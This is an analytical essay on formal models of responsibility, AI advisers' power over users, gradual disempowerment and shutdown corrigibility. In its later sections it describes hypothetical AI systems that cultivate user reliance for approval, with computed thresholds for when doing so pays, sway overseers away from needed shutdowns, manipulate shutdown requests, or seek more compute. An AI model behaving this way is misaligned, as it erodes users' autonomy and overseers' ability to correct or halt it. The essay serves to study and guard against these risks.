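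The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a prisoner on death row who will be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Both refuse at the same time, and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent. Each refusal was enough to guarantee the execution, so each party saw to it, but neither is blamable because neither could have prevented it alone.

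Being blamable for an outcome and seeing to it are closely related, however. In a one-shot game without uncertainty, a coalition is blamable for an outcome exactly when the outcome occurred and another choice by the coalition would have seen to its opposite. Naumov and Tao (2021) prove in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* that blamability can be defined in terms of seeing to it, even when agents have imperfect information, but that seeing to it can't be defined in terms of blamability.

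### Nobody responsible, or everybody

The clemency case is an example of a *responsibility gap*, a bad outcome for which no individual is responsible. Jiang and Naumov also study *diffusion*, in which several individuals are responsible for the same outcome and can each blame the others. For example, two factories pollute a river and kill fish that would have survived pollution from only one. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are blamable.

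Changing the order of decisions can remove a responsibility gap. In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires one woman and one man from each team to wear the same colour. They choose independently, wear three different colours, and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is blamable. If they instead choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, and each sees the earlier choices, either man could have matched Ann, so both are blamable. If Ann chooses last, only she could have guaranteed a match, so only she is blamable.

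The order of the decisions does not help assign responsibility in the clemency case. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can no longer save the prisoner. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, because the governor might have refused.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) examine one remedy, holding agents responsible for the gap itself. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have had the final say and would have been responsible for any execution. The board could therefore have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible, even though it couldn't guarantee that the prisoner would live. This is a useful way to describe the fault of someone who leaves no one accountable for a decision.

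Designers might prefer a procedure that never produces a gap. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when a decision is yes-or-no and everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no gap for either result if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, every possible path reaches a point where some agent can guarantee either result.

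Such an agent is always responsible, because it could have forced the opposite result. The converse takes a little more work:

1. Take the earliest point on a path at which anyone can guarantee either result. Suppose the agent who can do so is able to guarantee "no" but not "yes".
2. The decision could then continue to "no" through points at which this agent can always guarantee "no" and never "yes".
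3. Nobody else could guarantee "yes" at those points, and nobody could guarantee anything earlier. Nobody would be responsible for the "no", so the procedure would have a gap.

Naumov and Tao illustrate the theorem with a university dean who can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean controls the outcome at the start and so is responsible for every result, including those the committee chooses. No committee member can guarantee any outcome, so none is ever responsible. Robot *a* is in the same position at the gate as the dean, so delegating never relieves it of responsibility under this definition.

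Under a causal definition, more people are responsible. If the committee votes 2–1, the result depends on each member of the majority and on the dean.

The theorem fails when there are three possible results, because one agent may be able to prevent any particular result without being able to guarantee any. It also requires someone to be responsible whether the result is "yes" or "no", so if only one result is bad, a procedure can avoid gaps without a dictator, as the factories do. For procedures written as logical formulas in which each agent acts once in a fixed order, Jiang and Naumov show that testing for gaps is complete for the third level of a standard hierarchy of hard problems, and testing for diffusion is complete for the second. No efficient general test exists for either unless P = NP.

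### Shares, risks and negligence

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines both kinds of responsibility in a single model. A coalition has *forward* responsibility for a possible outcome if it is a smallest group that could guarantee from the start that the outcome is avoided. After the event, a coalition has *strategic* responsibility if, given what its members knew, it could have guaranteed a different outcome at some point. It has *causal* responsibility if a different choice by the coalition would have changed the outcome with everyone else's strategy held fixed.

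They then use the Shapley value to turn each of these into individual shares, which normally add up to 1. When the robots act simultaneously and *b* closes the gate after *a* delegates, *a* has all the strategic responsibility, and each robot has half the causal responsibility. If *b* can see the delegation first, the strategic responsibility is also split in half.

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, reject fixed shares. If two people shoot a third at the same time, they see a case for giving each more than half the responsibility of a lone gunman. They propose several measures based on how an agent's choices change the probability of a bad outcome, without assigning probabilities to what other people will do. Two of these correspond closely to forcing and influence:

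- The *worst-case* measure is the increase in the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the agent could have guaranteed not to exceed.
- The *risk* measure is the largest increase in the probability of the bad outcome that the agent's choice could have caused, over everything the others might have done.

When the robots at the gate choose simultaneously, the worst-case measure assigns 1 to *a* for delegating and 0 to *b*. The risk measure assigns 1 to both. The table applies the approaches to the two votes, assuming the candidate's victory was the bad outcome.

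| Measure | Each voter in the 11–0 vote | Each supporter in the 6–5 vote | Each opponent in the 6–5 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| individual power to prevent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baier and colleagues' causal share | 1/11 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Baier and colleagues' strategic share | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Heitzig and Hiller's worst-case measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heitzig and Hiller's risk measure | 1 | 1 | 0 |

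(Baier and colleagues give a causal share of 1/4 for each member of the majority in a 7–4 vote. By their own rule, it should be 1/7.)

Under the risk measure, every supporter is fully responsible in both votes, because each risked casting the deciding vote. Heitzig and Hiller don't want people to be able to dodge responsibility by pointing to what others happened to do. For the same reason, someone who fires a gun without knowing whether it is loaded is fully responsible even if it turns out to be empty.

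But the risk measure can make responsibility unavoidable. Suppose there are two acceptable candidates and one bad one, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Whichever acceptable candidate a voter picks, the bad one might win because the voter did not pick the other, so every voter scores 1 however they vote. Heitzig and Hiller's *negligence* measure avoids this by counting only the risk above the smallest available risk. But because every choice carries the same maximum risk, even someone who votes for the bad candidate scores 0. If voters may approve as many candidates as they like, approving everyone except the bad candidate is a safe option, and the two measures agree again.

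Heitzig and Hiller found no measure that satisfied all the conditions they wanted. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had earlier found a similar limit for groups that decide a question by judging several criteria. They proved, according to Jiang and Naumov, that a procedure with no responsibility gaps must be a dictatorship unless it lets different people be responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

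### What the agents knew

The best objection to causal definitions is that an outcome may depend on someone who had no way of knowing that it did. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor's treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure, and the doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1 even if the doctor did not know about the side effect.

They reply by separating responsibility from *blame*, which they define as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The shooter holding it has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each shooter thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has degree of blame 1/10. A court may instead judge blame by what the agent should have known. A doctor who ought to have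 read about the side effect and checked the patient's blood pressure would then have a high degree of blame.

Suppose *b* gives the command to close the gate, believing that *a* is equally likely to open it, close it or delegate. If *a* delegates, *b*'s degree of responsibility for the closed gate is 1. If *a* closes the gate, it is 1/2, because *b*'s command would have mattered after one change, *a* delegating instead. If *a* opens the gate, it is 0. *b*'s degree of blame is the average of these, 1/2. If we count only cases in which the result depends on *b*, the average falls to 1/3, which is the same as *b*'s influence.

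*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) notes that a causal test with the other agents' strategies held fixed requires full knowledge of those strategies, which is hard to get when some of the agents are people. Baier and colleagues give an example in which responsibility depends on those strategies. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, an assassin adds poison, and the person survives. If the assassin would have added the poison anyway, the bodyguard is responsible for the survival. If the assassin is a friend who adds poison only after seeing the antidote, to make the bodyguard look useful, then nobody is individually responsible. A record of events would look the same in both cases. With software agents, investigators may be able to restart the system from a saved state and change one action, which is rarely possible with people.

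One objection to strategic definitions is that they can excuse the person who seems most at fault. Jiang and Naumov describe an accident in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the lorry could not have stopped in time, so its driver could not guarantee avoiding the collision. The uncle could have avoided it by driving on, so he alone is responsible under the strategic definition. A natural reply is that the model starts too late. If it included the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow, the driver would also have had a way to prevent the crash.

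Knowledge matters for strategic definitions too. Suppose Alice holds a short straw and a long one, and Bob draws the short one without knowing which is which. He could have drawn the long one, but it seems wrong to blame him. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, therefore count a coalition as blameworthy only if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome, knew that it had one, and knew what it was. Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, hold agents accountable if they were deliberately involved, but blame them only if they also acted freely and knew that the result was bad.

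*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines responsibility in terms of agents' strategies and knowledge. Baier and colleagues object that in matching pennies, the second player can be responsible under this definition while the first is not, merely because the game diagram shows one move after the other. Neither player sees the other's coin, so they should be treated alike. Baier and colleagues instead require that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome from every situation the agent could not tell apart from the actual one. Under this requirement, neither player has strategic responsibility.

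### When people delegate to AI agents

These differences affect which agent is held responsible when several AI agents work on a task together. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in teams of language-model agents, assigns responsibility to the agent that acted at the earliest step where failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. The verifier is held responsible, because the team could still have recovered until then. This criterion is close to the deliberative version of seeing to it. A but-for test would identify both agents, since the failure would not have happened if the first had got the fact right.

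Blaming the last agent who could have stopped a failure will often mean blaming a human overseer, because companies tend to put human approval near the end of a process. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns of "moral crumple zones", Elish's term for arrangements in which human operators are held liable for failures they could not prevent. Within the AI system, an orchestrating agent may have authority over other agents but see little of their reasoning, while the agents that do the work lack the wider context.

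Adding a knowledge condition may not protect the overseer. Suppose an AI agent proposes actions, some of them harmful, and the overseer cannot tell which. If the only bad outcome is a harmful action going ahead, the overseer knows that rejecting everything would prevent it, and is therefore responsible for any harm that follows an approval. If blocking a useful action also counts as a bad outcome, the overseer, like Bob with the straws, is not responsible for a wrong guess. An organisation that expects its overseers to approve most requests should count both outcomes as bad, because it has effectively ruled out rejecting everything.

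The verdict also depends on the records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses an outside tool and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's request but not A's delegation. With such a log, investigators at the warehouse would see *b*'s command to close the gate but might miss that *a* could have opened it. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions whose full chain of delegation can be recovered. For a strategic test, the log would also have to record which other actions each agent could have taken.

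Other recent work gives agents or their designers ways to calculate responsibility in advance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a logic for systems with chance and rewards, and examines how agents should choose strategies if they take their responsibility into account. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) combine probability, strategic power and knowledge in one logic for groups that take risks. They also give an efficient procedure for checking whether a statement in the logic holds in a given model.

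When a person delegates a decision to an AI system, who is responsible for a bad result can depend on the definition used. Under the strategic test, the person is responsible, whatever the system does, if they could have made the decision themselves and guaranteed a good result. The system is responsible too only if it also had a way to guarantee a good result. Under a causal test, both can be responsible, while under the seeing-to-it test it is usually whoever acted last. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. The system's share of the blame may then fall on the company that built it, or on the person who delegated the decision if that person owns the system.

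## An adviser that can only talk

One proposal for controlling a powerful AI system is to let it answer questions but do nothing else. Writers on AI safety call such a system an *oracle* and the restriction *boxing*. The argument for boxing is that people can always ignore the answers. The standard worry is that they often won't, so a persuasive oracle can act through its users. Oberman models this worry mathematically, measuring a person's power by what they can guarantee and their adviser's power by how much difference it can make.

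### How advice becomes a habit

Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. In the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε in each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The next state of the world therefore has the distribution

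(1 − ε) × T₀(x) + ε × D(x, m),

where x is the current state, T₀ gives the probabilities of the next state when the person acts alone, and D gives them when the person follows message m.

The number ε is the person's *reliance* on the adviser, and it changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η(m) × (1 − ε).

Here η(m) is how strongly message m builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades with disuse. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, one message raises reliance from 0 to 10% and a second raises it to 19%. The formula doesn't include the quality of the advice, so a message can build reliance even if it recommends what the person was already going to do.

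### One measure for the person, another for the adviser

For each goal u, the person's power is the worst-case value

W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u.

The person picks a strategy π for the rounds in which they act alone, and the adviser picks a strategy σ for sending messages. V_u is the resulting total discounted reward for goal u. In this calculation, reliance stays fixed at its current level and π cannot depend on the messages. The person's power is the list of these values, one for every possible goal.

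The adviser's power is

Dev(x, ε) = the largest possible distance, over all σ, between f(σ, ε) and f(default),

where f records the discounted share of time that the world spends in each state with each action. The distance is *total variation*, the biggest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the adviser can change nothing and 1 if it can replace the person's default course entirely. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power similarly in 1957, as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do.

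We use different measures because we want to know what the person can still secure and how much the adviser could disrupt. The adviser's ability to wreck things should therefore count as power even if it helps no one. Using one measure for both could credit the adviser with the person's own resourcefulness, or miss a message that changes nothing today but removes options.

Oberman requires four things of the measures:

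- They must not depend on a probability distribution over goals, which critics of the power-seeking theorems regard as their weak point.
- They must measure steering and not luck.
- They must be zero when the messages have no effect, and must match the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
- They must allow a subtraction that shows how much less the person attains than they could have attained at the start.

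The adviser's measure is meant to meet the third condition, and the person's measure is meant to meet the fourth. Oberman holds that both meet the first two, but I doubt that the person's measure meets the second. Someone in a comfortable situation that they cannot change has a high guaranteed value for comfort, just as robot *b* can "force" a rusted gate to stay closed. Comparing people across every goal reduces this problem, but it returns when Oberman calculates losses using only the goal the person had at the start.

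The minimum over σ comes from the republican view of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls *non-domination*. On this view, nobody should be able to interfere in a person's choices without being answerable to that person. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a row of open doors, which do not make a person free if a doorkeeper could easily close one. An adviser whose user follows 40% of its recommendations is like a doorkeeper for those decisions, even if all its current advice is good.

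### Why more reliance helps the adviser

Oberman proves that as reliance rises, the adviser's reach never shrinks, and the value the person can guarantee never rises for any goal. The proof needs the *Echo* assumption that whatever the person might do, some message (or random mix of messages) recommends that action and leads to the same results.

Suppose reliance rises from 20% to 50%. The adviser can now send its old messages 40% of the time and otherwise recommend whatever the person would have done alone. The person then acts alone in 50% of rounds, follows the old advice in 20%, and follows advice that matches their own choice in 30%. Their overall behaviour is the same as at 20% reliance. The adviser can therefore still do everything it could do before, including the worst thing.

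Without Echo, an adviser can lose power when the person relies on it more. For example, if it wants the person to choose A but can only say "choose B", it is more likely to get A if the person ignores it. Echo is a reasonable assumption for a language model, which can write almost anything.

The assumption has another effect in the warehouse gate example. Suppose robot *a* wants the gate open, but out of habit delegates to *b* on a fraction ε of occasions and otherwise opens the gate itself.

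| | Scenario 1 (delegation works) | Scenario 2 (delegating closes the gate) |
|---|---|---|
| chance of an open gate that *a* can guarantee | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |
| *b*'s reach, by Oberman's formula | ε | ε |
| *b*'s influence | ε | 0 |

In scenario 2, *b*'s choice of command makes no difference, yet the formula gives *b* the same reach as in scenario 1. The formula compares the result with what *a* would have done alone, so *b* gets credit for the effect of being consulted. Echo excludes this case because none of *b*'s commands opens the gate.

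The loss of guarantees also has an upper limit. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, then for every goal

value attainable alone − guaranteed value ≤ ε/(1 − γ)².

The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so the limit is informative only if ε is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the total is at most 10. Reliance of 5% could reduce the total by up to 5, and at 10% the limit is 10, which rules nothing out. With γ = 0.99, the limit rules nothing out even at 1% reliance. The limit is this loose because it allows for a single bad step that ruins every later round.

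### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Oberman's smallest example has a person who chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always choose the hard task. The adviser can send an ordinary answer or a message that cultivates reliance, and both recommend the easy task. (A third message repeats the person's own choice, so that Echo holds.)

The adviser's reward is the user's approval. An ordinary answer earns 1, and a message that cultivates reliance earns 0.9 because it is slightly less useful. Approval also rises one for one with reliance, since people who defer to an adviser second-guess it less. Each cultivating message closes 1% of the remaining gap between current and total reliance, and reliance does not fade.

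By sending the first cultivating message, the adviser therefore loses 0.1 now and gains 0.01 in every later round. If the relationship has no end, those later gains add up to 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ). This sum exceeds 0.1 only when γ is above 0.909, so a less patient adviser never cultivates.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the operator wipes the adviser's memory after each session, returning reliance to 0. In a 15-round session, the first message can produce gains in 14 later rounds, and these total 0.097. In a 16-round session, they total 0.102. The best policy is to cultivate in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

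The extra round does little harm by itself. In a 16-round session the adviser cultivates once, and reliance reaches 1%. In a 30-round session it does so 12 times, and reliance reaches 11%. The large losses come from relationships with no end:

| Discount factor | Cultivating messages before the adviser stops | Reliance when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |
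| 0.999 | 459 | 99% |

The person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round, so the last column is also the share of value they can no longer guarantee.

The result holds for an adviser with one ordinary objective and no desire for power, whereas the power-seeking theorems average over many possible goals. But the result depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval, and without it the adviser would never cultivate reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. That evidence fits the assumption but doesn't establish how large the effect is, and the threshold of 15 rounds depends on its size.

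### What each safeguard limits

Oberman splits the person's loss into parts:

total loss = loss through past steering + loss of guarantees − credit for help.

Suppose an adviser talks someone into selling their house, and the person then stops using the adviser. They have regained their guarantees, because nobody else now directs their choices, but the house is still gone, which is a loss through past steering. The three safeguards that Oberman compares affect these losses differently.

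| Safeguard | Loss of guarantees | Loss through past steering | Incentive to build reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| one check at launch | no useful limit | no limit | remains |
| permanent cap on reliance | at most cap/(1 − γ)² | no limit | remains if the cap leaves room |
| regular memory wipe | no general limit | no limit | gone if sessions are short enough |

The launch check confirms that reliance starts low and that no message shifts the probabilities by more than the current level of reliance. Every message meets the second condition, because if a person follows advice 5% of the time, a message can't shift the probabilities by more than 5 percentage points. A stricter threshold would not help, because the adviser can build reliance with messages that don't shift the probabilities at all.

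A cap has to come from outside the conversation. For example, a hospital might require its doctors to make some diagnoses unaided. With γ = 0.95, the limit in the table is informative only for caps below 5%, and few organisations would pay for an assistant whose advice their staff followed so rarely.

Even a cap of 1% does not prevent steering. Suppose the adviser keeps recommending a step into a worse situation that the person can never leave. If they take it with probability 1% per round, the chance that they have taken it is 63% after 100 rounds and 99% after 500. The expected loss measured at launch with γ = 0.95 is only 3.2 out of a possible 20, because discounting shrinks the later losses. It is close to the full 20 if measured from round 500. I think the later measurement is better for an irreversible harm.

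Wiping the memory works by changing the adviser's incentives, so an adviser that wanted influence for some reason other than approval could still cultivate reliance in every round. In the example, reliance would then reach 13% by the end of a 15-round session, or 77% if each message closed 10% of the gap instead of 1%.

### When the adviser means well

Oberman's credit for help covers cases like the harmless adviser described earlier, which reduces what a person can guarantee but not the value they get. The credit is the difference between what the person can attain given the adviser's actual messages and what they could guarantee against the worst messages. Here the credit is ε per round, which cancels the loss of guarantees. The loss minus the credit can be negative if the advice lets the person do something they could not have done alone.

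Adding the credit back answers the complaint that the total treats help as harm, but it removes the guarantee from the total. The total then equals the value the person could have attained at the start minus the value they can attain now, which measures how well things are going. Computing it also requires knowing the adviser's actual policy, which the worst case was meant to make unnecessary. An evaluator who wants to know whether the person could resist a change in that policy has to look at the guarantee separately.

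Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, grants that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. In one scenario, humanity has grown decadent and decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. The AI stops the attack only if it can act against human wishes. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone can still step in for the right reasons, as parents do with children.

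I read this as a dispute about how much losing a guarantee matters, which is no reason to stop measuring the loss. Luck's argument depends on the AI having the right motives, and Luck is not confident that a superintelligent AI would.

The worst case also becomes useless if it includes too many opponents. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual, so nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reject the argument. Either way, a person facing a hostile coalition of everyone else can guarantee almost nothing in any society, so a measure that assumed such a coalition would give nearly the same result for good and bad societies. Oberman avoids this problem by treating only the adviser as hostile.

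### What the model leaves out

The first of several limits Oberman acknowledges is that the person's goals never change in the model. An adviser might change what someone wants, and that person would then have no complaint. The model measures everything against the original goal, so a welcome change of mind would register as a loss, just as a manipulated one would.

The model also assumes that skills never fade. The driver who can't find the route alone has lost a skill as well as a habit of checking, so the model omits a harm present in its own introductory example. A memory wipe would end the driver's reliance on the assistant but would not restore their sense of direction, and a cap would not fully protect it.

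A single number for reliance is also crude, because someone may follow all of an assistant's driving directions but ignore its views on their marriage. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, has separate scales for the user's values, their actions, the authority they give the AI and their dependence on it. Users who cannot get through the day without the assistant are at the severe end of the dependence scale. A version of the model with several kinds of reliance could start from these scales.

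People in the model either obey a message or ignore it, but a real driver might infer from an odd recommendation that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who can use advice this way can guarantee at least as much as someone in the model, so Oberman's limit on the loss still holds but overstates the loss. Nobody has shown whether what that person can guarantee falls steadily as reliance rises.

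Even with these limits, a growing ε gives a precise meaning to "undue influence". Work on shutdown includes the condition that a system must not unduly influence its overseer.

### Losing influence with nobody taking it

A cap works only if the relationship it limits cannot weaken it. But the managers and regulators who enforce caps use AI advisers too, and Oberman's guarantees cover only one relationship at a time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider a whole society that is changing, and argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seeking power, simply because firms, governments and individuals keep choosing the cheaper or better machine.

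They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interests. One is explicit action, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. The other is institutions' dependence on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to keep their populations educated and reasonably content.

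If AI replaces most of this work, the second kind of influence weakens, and trying to repair one institution can strain another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the government's payments, and it no longer needs their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A pause would delay the loss of influence, but the argument requires only that AI eventually becomes the cheaper choice for most kinds of work.

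### Which guarantees would survive

Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI systems to propose laws, draft them and explain what existing laws mean. If voting rights stayed the same, a majority could still force the election of its candidate, and each voter's Penrose-Banzhaf influence would be the same as today. But the majority might no longer control what happens after the election, such as whether rents fall or a war ends, which is usually what voters care about.

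*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the right to overrule a superintelligent system is worth little to people who lack the practical capacity to use it. Independent central banks are acceptable partly because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have also lost any realistic means of recovering it. A vote that still let citizens dismiss the government and replace its advisers would be such a means.

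Owning wealth doesn't guarantee that people keep their influence or their purchasing power. If a household's wealth doubles while the economy grows tenfold, its share of total wealth falls by four fifths, so it has much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. If AI companies' demand also makes land five times as expensive, the household can buy only 40% as much land as before. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also keep their rights only as long as the state enforces them.

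The guarantee most at risk is people's power to block a government by refusing to work or fight for it, which no constitution lists. If enough soldiers refuse to fire or enough workers stay at home, the government cannot carry out its plans. In the language of game forms, these groups can *prevent* certain outcomes. Once the government has machines that can do the same jobs, it has a new action available, and refusal no longer prevents those outcomes. Votes and property rights have depended on this power, because a government that ignored them risked mass refusal.

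The best evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenues and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This evidence is suggestive at most, since these countries differ from others in many ways, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If already strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that produced them, timing matters a great deal. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing the use of AI models, therefore urges legislatures to act before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens.

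Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI ownership of assets and mandating human oversight, but expect these measures to be stopgaps because anyone who evades them gains an advantage. They also suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests in institutions too fast or complex for them to follow. Delegates might preserve much human influence, but they would recreate Oberman's problem on a larger scale. A citizen whose delegate makes 90% of their political decisions can count on only the remaining 10% if the delegate stops serving them.

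## The instruction to shut down

Someone who relies on an AI system may still be able to switch it off. The switch protects them only if it works and they use it when they should. They therefore need the power to force a halt, and the system's influence over their decision to use that power must be limited.

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* for a system that tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive those people. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because, as the power-seeking theorems suggest, a system can pursue most goals more easily while it is switched on. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines the shutdown part of corrigibility precisely enough for proofs.

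### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the model, the system acts, the human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, the system responds, and it then either shuts down or keeps running. The outcome has some value U for the human, where 0 is neutral. In the running example, a chatbot tries to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It can affect whether the user asks it to stop by what it says, and it can also ignore the request. Shutting down the system includes shutting down any other agents it has created.

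A system's policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

- *Obedience*: if the human asks for shutdown, it happens with probability 1. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" means that we set the request by hand, so the condition also covers situations in which the human would not have asked.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks whenever, given what they can observe, they expect to be better off if the system shuts down. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
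- *Caution*: if the system were shut down, the human's expected value would be at least 0.

Obedience lets the human force a halt, as long as the system follows the policy in question. Vigilance limits the system's influence by requiring that nothing the system does stops the human from requesting a shutdown when they need to. Without caution, a system could be perfectly obedient but never receive a request, because it had made itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do more harm than leaving it on.

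Carey and Everitt also define a *weak* version, in which the system must obey only the requests that occur. A system that never receives a request passes this test even if its switch is disconnected, whereas the full version requires that the switch would have worked if a request had come.

### Why the human doesn't lose on average

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected value of at least 0.

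1. Take any situation in which the human, given what they can observe, would expect to be better off after a shutdown. A vigilant human asks for one and an obedient system complies, so the human gets the value of shutting down.
2. In every other situation, the human can expect to do at least as well as if the system shut down.
3. Averaged over all situations, the human therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down. By caution, that is at least 0.

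*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) summarises the result as a guarantee that the system will not harm its overseer. "Harm" here means an expected loss. Suppose a task is worth 10 to the human nine times in ten and −20 one time in ten, and the human can't tell which in advance. Continuing is worth 7 on average, so a vigilant human need not ask for shutdown, even though one run in ten goes badly.

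The conditions also permit a useless system. A human who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, and a system that always complies with that human does nothing. The conditions also do not rule out every kind of manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighed the manipulation, a vigilant human would have no need to shut the system down.

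### A needed shutdown that doesn't happen

Suppose 20% of a machine's tasks are harmful. A harmless task is worth 1 to the person in charge, and a shutdown is worth 0. If the person is free to judge, they recognise harmful tasks and ask for shutdown exactly when one comes up.

In one version, the machine always obeys an instruction to shut down, but its reports are so reassuring that the person gives the instruction in only 30% of the cases that need it. In another, the person judges freely and always gives the instruction when necessary, but the machine shuts down only 90% of the time.

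| | Person asks when needed | Instruction takes effect | Needed shutdown happens | Average value if a harmful task costs 5 | Average value if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both conditions hold | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| machine sways the person | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0.1 | −6.2 |
| unreliable switch | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The person with the reassuring machine can force a halt at any moment, but a list of the outcomes they can guarantee would be the same whether they asked for a halt in 1% of the cases that needed one or in none. The person with the unreliable switch is free of the machine's influence but can't force a halt. Neither the ability to force a halt nor freedom from the machine's influence is enough on its own.

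A test based on average results could miss both faults. If a harmful task does 5 units of harm, both machines are still better on average than no machine. The reassuring machine becomes worse than none once the harm exceeds about 5.7, and the one with the unreliable switch once it exceeds 40. If the harm is great enough, any chance of missing a needed shutdown makes a machine worse than none.

### Good results without the power to halt

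Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also consider systems that decide for themselves when to shut down. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, whatever the human actually says. If the policy is also cautious, this too ensures an expected value of at least 0. The proof is the same, except that the system shuts down in step 1 without needing the request.

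Shutdown alignment promises good results but doesn't let the human force a halt. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a chatbot that manipulates the user's request, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what they asked. The chatbot shuts down whenever it should, but if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, it gives them a value of −1, whereas shutting down would give 0.

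Under some conditions, a shutdown aligned system has to let the human decide whether it shuts down. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system must be at least weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and is sufficiently uncertain about the human's values. Sufficiently uncertain means that whenever the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, the system can't rule out that shutdown is needed.

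*Non-obstruction*, an idea of Alexander Turner's, concerns what would happen if the human wanted something else. Carey and Everitt's version starts with a list of other values the human might have and how the human would behave with each. A policy is non-obstructive if, for every entry, the human does at least as well as if the system shut down. With a short list, this guarantees only how well the human does, so a machine with a broken switch is still non-obstructive if the human would not want to stop it under any of the listed values.

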